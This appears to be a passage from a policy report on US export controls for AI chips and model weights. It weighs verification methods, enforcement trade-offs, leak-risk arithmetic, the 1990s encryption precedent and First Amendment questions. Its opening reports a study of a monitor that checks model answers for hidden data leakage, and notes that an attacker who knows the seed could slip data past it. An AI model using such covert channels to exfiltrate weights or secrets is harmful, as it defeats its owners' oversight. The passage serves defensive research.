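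In tests on four models, this method caught every simulated hacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. A hacker who knew the seed could hide data more carefully, and on Qwen3-30B-A3B leaked about 0.03 bits per token through 250 answers without setting off the alarm. At that rate, a service sending out a terabyte of text a day would take about three years to leak a one-terabyte model, assuming four bytes per token, but it could leak a password or encryption key almost immediately.

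These are laboratory results on open models much smaller than the leading closed ones. The method also assumes that the logs have not been falsified, that the checking server is secure and that data cannot leave the building by another route. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes through a data centre's external network link, not only answers to users.

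For a popular service, checking answers is more practical than the output limits in the January 2025 rule. But the check works only if the owner of the weights wants to catch a thief. A French developer that chose to send its own model to Mumbai could use another connection or leave the transfer out of its logs.

### Locking weights to approved chips

A developer can encrypt its weights and release the key only to chips that prove their identity and show they are running approved software. Each chip then decrypts the model inside a protected area that the data centre's staff can't read. Someone who copied the encrypted file couldn't use it without the key.

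Encrypting model weights so that they run only on chips holding a key would restore some of the control a developer loses when it sends weights abroad. A bank in Mumbai could run a model on its own premises without being able to copy it, and the developer could refuse to renew the key if the bank broke its contract. BIS already controls the release of decryption keys, so a licence could name the chips that may receive one.

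Some of the hardware for technical checks already exists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that the H100 has confidential computing, which protects data while the chip processes it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments require such features on advanced chips. But a determined owner can attack a machine they physically control. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory to extract keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors.

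Locking also can't show that no unencrypted copy exists. The developer has one, or can make one, and could send it to anyone.

### Marking a model

A developer can also mark a model to make stolen copies recognisable. The developer can train the model to give a strange answer to a secret question that nobody would ask by chance, or slightly adjust many weights in a pattern that only it knows. If each customer's copy has a different mark, the developer can also tell whose copy leaked.

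Developers can already watermark a model so that copies can be identified, and Mistral's leaked model carried one of these watermarks. But further training may weaken or remove a watermark, and a thief who knows the method can look for it. Investigators also need access to the suspect model. They can query a public chatbot, but they can't test a model that a foreign military runs on its own network. A clear match shows where the model came from, but not who sent it or whether the US Bureau of Industry and Security had authorised the transfer.

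### Measuring a training run

An auditor can estimate the operations in a training run from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak used × seconds in use

A customer that rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days can't exceed about 3.8 × 10^25 operations at 16-bit precision, even if every chip runs at its peak throughout. An auditor can therefore rule out a run of 10^26 operations without looking at the customer's data. For a company with 30,000 chips, the auditor would also need to know what the chips were doing.

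*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses having an inspector repeat parts of a declared training run. The developer would save copies of the model during training. The inspector would choose two consecutive copies, repeat the training from the first and compare the result with the second. Rounding differences would prevent an exact match, so the two sides would have to agree on a tolerance. Repeating 1 per cent of a 10^26-operation run would take 1,000 H100s about a month at 40 per cent of their peak.

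This can expose a false account of a declared run, but not a second run on chips that the developer never mentioned. Chip counts and location checks would help detect such a run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposed meters inside the chips that could record operations without relying on the developer's logs, but the meters are still at the design stage.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a company did a calculation correctly without revealing its data, but they are far too slow at present. Rinberg and colleagues report that proofs for models the size of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, take hundreds to thousands of seconds for each token of output. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that the proof systems it reviewed also reveal the model's architecture, which developers often keep secret.

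### What one more firm costs

| Check | Cost of covering another firm | What a foreign operator must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Location timing | Almost nothing if landmark servers are nearby | Software that replies to outside servers |
| Random returns | Shipping and examining perhaps 22 chips | Losing the use of chips at short notice |
| On-site inspection | Another visit | Access to the building and its records |
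| Checking answers | Computing power for a sample of its traffic | Logs of customers' requests |
| Locked weights | Little, if its chips have the right features | Dependence on whoever controls the keys |
| Repeating part of a training run | Weeks of chip time and expert work | Access to code, data and saved models |

Location timing is the cheapest technical check to extend. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year if a million chips shared them. IAPS had earlier estimated less than $1 million for several years. Grunewald works at IAPS, so these estimates come from supporters of the idea. But even ten times the higher figure, or $125 per chip each year, would be small compared with the price of a chip.

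Following up the results would cost more. If 0.45 per cent of a million chips failed each year, 4,500 would stop responding simply because they had broken. BIS could concentrate on firms with unusually many unresponsive chips, but someone would still have to visit those firms.

### Will anyone abroad agree?

Foreign governments may suspect that a chip which reports its location to an American company can also do other things. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia says its location software can't disable a chip. IAPS says the timing method lets owners prove roughly where their chips are and doesn't allow invasive monitoring. Both replies would be less convincing if Washington later added the remote locks that some supporters of tracking also propose. Hackers could also exploit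 a flaw in any new function that responds to outside messages, so a system that only signs a random number is easier to defend than one that can shut down a data centre.

Checks on how customers use chips are much more intrusive. Tang and Tran report that experts worried a customer could divide a large job among ten clusters. To catch this, regulators might have to set their thresholds ten times lower, and cloud companies might have to compare customers' payments, identities and working patterns. Most of the people affected would be ordinary researchers and businesses. Some of the experts replied that a well-chosen threshold would still exclude routine work, because frontier training runs use far more computing power.

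An operator could protect its customers' privacy by running the checks itself and sending BIS only the results. But BIS would still rely on self-reporting unless it or an independent auditor could test the system.

Buyers who dislike the checks may choose other suppliers. Tang and Tran warn that each new layer of monitoring gives countries another reason to build computing power they control, which would eventually reduce American influence. IAPS argues that location checks could instead help sales by reducing the need for restrictions on whole countries. A Malaysian hospital that now waits for a licence might accept a location check if it meant getting its chips sooner, but the November 2026 rule does not offer that exchange.

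## How should reach be weighed against enforceability?

Covering more companies brings more dangerous transfers under a rule, but officials may then stop a smaller share of them. The two effects multiply:

effect = share of risky transfers the rule covers × share of covered transfers it stops

Here are two invented rules:

| Rule | Covers | Stops | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: 5 developers | 70 per cent | 90 per cent | 0.63 |
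| Wide: 500 firms | 98 per cent | 50 per cent | 0.49 |

The narrow rule stops 63 of every 100 risky transfers, and the wide rule stops 49. The wide rule would have to stop about 64 per cent of the transfers it covers to match the narrow one.

The wide rule stops fewer transfers only because it draws inspectors away from the original five developers. If officials kept watching those five just as closely and never checked the other 495 firms, they would still stop 63 transfers. If the wide rule stops a fifth of the new firms' transfers, it is worthwhile as long as officials still stop at least 82 per cent of the transfers by the original five. An agency could maintain that rate by reserving staff for the largest developers.

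The narrow rule has a different weakness, since buyers can go to a supplier it doesn't cover. If 22 per cent of the buyers it stops find another supplier, its effect also falls to 0.49. The comparison therefore depends on how easily buyers can switch, which varies a great deal between chips, closed models and open models.

Nobody has measured these shares for a real control, and counting transfers treats a single cyberweapon like a shipment of spare chips.

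### When one copy is enough

If a rule stops half of all attempts, a buyer who makes three separate attempts has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If it stops 90 per cent, the chance is 27 per cent. One success in three gets a chip smuggler a third of the chips, but it gets someone seeking a model's weights the whole model.

For weights, it therefore makes more sense to ask how likely it is that no copy leaks at all. If each of n holders has the same chance p of a leak in a year, and the leaks are independent:

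chance of no leak = (1 − p)^n

With p at an illustrative 1 per cent:

| Holders | No leak in one year | No leak in five years | Yearly risk per holder that would give a 95 per cent chance of no leak in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 per cent | 78 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 50 | 61 per cent | 8 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 500 | Under 1 per cent | Almost zero | 0.01 per cent |

The independence assumption matters most in the bottom row. Many holders may use the same software or cloud company, so a single flaw could expose them all. If either every holder leaks or none does, the chance of no leak is 99 per cent for any number of holders. Real cases probably lie between this and full independence, because holders share software but have different employees.

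Holders also differ in how careful they are. If 49 of 50 holders each have a 0.4 per cent chance of a leak and the last has a 30 per cent chance, the average is still about 1 per cent, and the chance of no leak is 58 per cent, close to the figure in the table. Refusing a copy to the one careless holder would raise the chance of no leak to 82 per cent. It would be hard to raise it as much by tightening standards for everyone.

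The calculation counts the companies that hold the weights, not all the companies a rule covers. A rule could cover 500 firms and allow only five of them to have a copy. The calculation therefore supports limiting the number of copies, and a broad licensing rule is one way to do that. Developers of closed models already have a commercial reason to limit copies.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

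The closest precedent is encryption software, which, like model weights, is easy to copy. In the early 1990s, the State Department controlled strong encryption as a munition. American companies that wanted to sell software abroad generally had to weaken its encryption or get a licence. Netscape, for example, offered a browser with 128-bit keys at home and one with 40-bit keys abroad. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. In 1995, Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message protected by the 40-bit version in eight days.

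Strong encryption spread abroad despite U.S. export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and people abroad soon had copies. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. The controls did not apply to printed books, so PGP's supporters later printed the source code, sent the books to Europe, scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. Foreign companies were also writing their own encryption software. A 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

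The Commerce Department, which had taken over most of the controls in 1996, relaxed them in January 2000. Companies could then export most retail encryption products of any key length after a single technical review. People could post source code online if they notified the department.

Some controls remain. Ordinary phones and browsers generally need no licence, but makers of some products must file an annual report or ask BIS to classify the product. Exporters may still need a licence for embargoed countries, listed companies and certain government customers. BIS also enforces these rules. In 2014 Wind River Systems, an Intel subsidiary, paid $750,000 after disclosing that it had exported software containing encryption without the required licences. The rules apply widely but impose light duties on most companies, and they have lasted much longer than the strict version.

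Netscape and other large companies obeyed the strict controls, so many foreign users received weaker products. That may have helped American intelligence agencies, although outsiders can't tell how much. The controls also did lasting harm to security. In 2015 researchers described an attack called FREAK, which tricked some browsers and websites into using the old export-grade encryption that their software still supported.

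PGP is a good comparison for an open model, since its author gave it away and nobody could recall it, but a poor one for a closed model. A skilled programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, whereas a competitor needs a great deal of computing power to train a leading model. PGP also ran on a home computer, while a trillion-weight model needs several servers. The encryption story is therefore strong evidence against restricting software that is already public, but much weaker evidence against restricting a file that only a few companies have.

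### Are model weights speech?

The encryption controls also led to the court cases that lawyers now cite when discussing model weights. The State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, publish either an encryption program called Snuffle or a paper describing it. Bernstein sued under the First Amendment and won in a federal district court. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed that the program's source code was protected speech, because cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas.

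Lawyers disagree about what the panel decided on machine-readable object code. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, say the panel denied that object code was speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, says it expressly left the question open. Rozenshtein's reading is better. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the dispute ended before they could rule, so the opinion is not binding.

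Other appeals courts did issue binding decisions. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that encryption source code was protected speech, but that courts should also consider what the code could do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit gave some protection to a program that unlocked DVDs but upheld an order against distributing it, so code can be restricted even when it is protected.

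Rozenshtein argues that weights fall outside this protection in most cases, because people use them mainly to tell a machine what to do and can't read them as they read source code. Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion, although they think training algorithms probably are protected. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise treats sharing weights as conduct.

Weights could be defended as scientific data, like a DNA sequence, which is also hard to read. Rozenshtein accepts that data may deserve protection, but answers that people mostly use weights to run a model, not to describe the world. He also borrows the law professor Orin Kerr's example that giving someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but doesn't make the padlock speech.

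The opposing case starts with the rights of people who use models. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that a model's output is speech and that the government should not decide which answers it may give. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power over both the publication and the use of open models. Rozenshtein concedes that a rule that stopped people from using a model could violate their rights, since a government can't ban a video game just because its object code is unreadable. But most people use models through a website and never need the weights.

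No court has settled the question. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required officials to decide quickly, prove they had grounds for a ban and allow prompt review by a court. Export licensing meets these conditions poorly, because a review can last 90 days and the 2018 export control law restricts court challenges.

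The constitutional risk is greatest for a rule against publishing weights and smallest for one against selling a secret file to a single foreign company. The January 2025 control covered only unpublished weights, so it mostly avoided this risk but left a large gap in coverage. Still, the leading American models were closed, and the rule would have restricted sales of their weights to most of the world, so *The Open Weight Paradox* goes too far in arguing that the exemptions made the rule "largely symbolic".

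Using sanctions law instead would not avoid the issue. The Harvard Law Review notes that Congress has barred the President from using emergency economic powers to control "informational materials", and that these may include a model and its answers.

### Close every route or guard a few points?

BIS has favoured wide rules for chips under both recent administrations because a buyer refused in California may be able to order the same servers through a third country such as Malaysia. The known smuggling cases ran through such countries.

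That argument is weaker for closed weights, because only a few companies can supply a leading closed model, while chips pass through thousands of buyers and resellers. Adding Malaysia to a rule on weights would cover few new sources. It would matter mainly if a developer had already sent copies there.

Supporters of narrow rules would focus on points where a few companies control what everyone else needs. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chip factories, large server makers and the biggest cloud companies are obvious candidates.

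Hoefer (2025), in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*, opposed a more aggressive approach that could greatly expand the Entity List. Keeping a familiar rule is practical because companies have already trained their staff and bought software to follow it. But a narrow rule needs regular revision. If customers move from large cloud companies to small ones, a rule aimed at the large ones covers less of the trade each year, even if nobody breaks the law.

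### Control the chips and leave the weights alone

This is roughly what the United States does now that BIS has removed its control on weights.

The policy focuses enforcement on hardware, which officials can count. It also makes it harder to offer a stolen model to millions of users. It applies to both open and closed models, since both need hardware.

The policy does little against someone who needs only one copy of a model's weights, such as a group planning a cyberattack. It also depends on chip controls staying strict. If Washington approves large chip sales to China, as it did in 2026, chip controls do less to make up for missing controls on weights.

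### Put the duties on developers at home

A government can require its own developers to protect their weights from theft by anyone. The inspectors, logs, employees and courts are then all in one country. This requirement can also address theft directly, whereas export licensing depends on people applying for permission, which hackers will not do.

Better security and fewer copies can reduce the risk of a leak equally. If 50 holders each have a 1 per cent yearly risk of a leak, the chance of no leak in a year is 61 per cent. Halving either the risk per holder or the number of holders raises that chance to about 78 per cent. A domestic regulator could work on both.

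Graylin and Rosenwasser want the United States to keep its models open to foreign customers and regulate developers at home. In response to the objection that regulation would let China take the lead, they point out that Chinese developers had filed more than 700 generative models with the authorities by the end of 2025. Chinese providers must pass a security assessment before offering a model to the public. This is good evidence that an industry can grow quickly under advance review, but not that such review makes weights harder to steal, because much of the Chinese review concerns content.

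Mark and Scher discuss a stronger system, in which developers would need approval to train or release certain models. They suggest borrowing from nuclear regulation and requiring safeguards such as keeping systems off outside networks and preventing weights from leaving those systems. They think Congress would have to pass a new law and worry that ordinary rule-making is too slow for AI.

American law is some way from this. Graylin and Rosenwasser list state laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois, but these focus mainly on safety plans and incident reports. The White House planned to exempt open models from the federal government's voluntary review, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and complains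 that the government had not published the framework by October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

Secrecy makes domestic rules harder to follow and to challenge. Londono (2026) warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten lawful expression. A published security standard with a right of appeal would be less open to that objection than private pressure on one company.

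A security duty still wouldn't bind foreign developers or stop an American developer from deliberately selling its weights abroad. An export rule limited to such sales would cover the second gap and apply to the same few developers that security inspectors would already be visiting.

### Agree the controls with allies

CSIS argues that American controls on chips can't succeed unless other countries change their behaviour too. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, and by one estimate a typical chip's inputs cross borders about 70 times before the chip reaches its buyer. An American official said in 2022 that controls imposed by the United States alone would "lose effectiveness over time".

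Allied controls can improve both reach and enforceability. They cover suppliers that American law has difficulty reaching, and each government can investigate within its own borders. For closed weights, the group of countries needed might be small, because few have developers near the frontier. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reportedly made a limited deal of this kind on chip-making equipment without waiting for a larger body to agree.

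The drawback is that every member must uphold the agreement. If one country licenses transfers freely, developers may store their weights there. A small group of allies also can't restrict Chinese developers, who produce the strongest open models. Governments would have to justify the agreement by the value of keeping closed models closed for a few more months, and they may disagree about that value.

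### Have no controls on models

One of the two main arguments against model controls is that foreign customers can get a good substitute. According to Just Security, Chinese open models have spread in ways much harder to contain than physical goods. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen. They add that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, has advised customers to use open models so that they control their own systems.

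The other argument is that export controls would damage open research. Another article in Just Security warns that they would destroy open access, because a developer can't check the identity of everyone who downloads a file and still let anyone download it. It proposes judging models one by one instead. That would spare harmless models, but officials would have to test each important model before its release, since they could not recall it afterwards.

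Companies' positions tend to match what they sell. *open weights* (Masnick, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models, organised an open letter against restrictions on those models. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, but Anthropic, which has released no open models, did not. Anthropic says it doesn't want a ban, but Masnick argues that the limits it does want would remove what makes open models useful.

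Doubts about enforcement predate the first control on weights. In 2024 the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, asked how the United States could restrict software when it was struggling to keep physical goods out of Russia, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Potential US Export Controls on AI Could Cause Problems, Think Tank Says*. This is a good objection to controls on open models but a weaker one for closed models, since most of their developers want to keep the weights secret anyway.

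Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the chip controls as evidence that denying access to technology fails, because Chinese models improved despite them. But the models might have improved faster with more chips. The stronger argument against model controls is that people abroad can use open models instead, but it fails whenever a closed model can do something dangerous that no open model can. Without controls, the developer of such a model would be largely free, legally, to decide whether to sell it abroad.

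### Does a weak rule still deter lawful companies?

Supporters of a wide rule can argue that it doesn't need many inspections to be useful, because large companies obey the law even when they are unlikely to be caught. There is some evidence for this. Netscape weakened its product for foreign customers, and Anthropic switched off two models within hours of a legally doubtful order in June 2026.

The critics' reply is that such a rule burdens only the companies that obey it. Honest sellers pay for lawyers and lose customers, while a smuggler carries on as before. Both sides can be right about the same rule, so it helps to separate the two groups. In another invented example, lawful firms stop 95 per cent of the risky transfers they would otherwise make, and officials stop 10 per cent of everyone else's:

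| Share of covered risky transfers that come from lawful firms | Share the rule stops |
|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 78 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 27 per cent |

These figures are based on the assumption that buyers give up when a lawful firm refuses to sell to them. If a buyer goes to a smuggler instead, the firm loses the sale and the rule does not stop the purchase. This happens with chips, but smuggled chips cost more and arrive in smaller numbers, so the rule still has some effect.

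A closed model is different because the lawful developer may have the only copies. If it refuses to sell the weights, the buyer has to steal them or settle for a weaker model. The burden is easier to justify because it falls on the one company whose compliance matters. Once a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model, the buyer can use that instead, and the refusal only loses the American company a sale.
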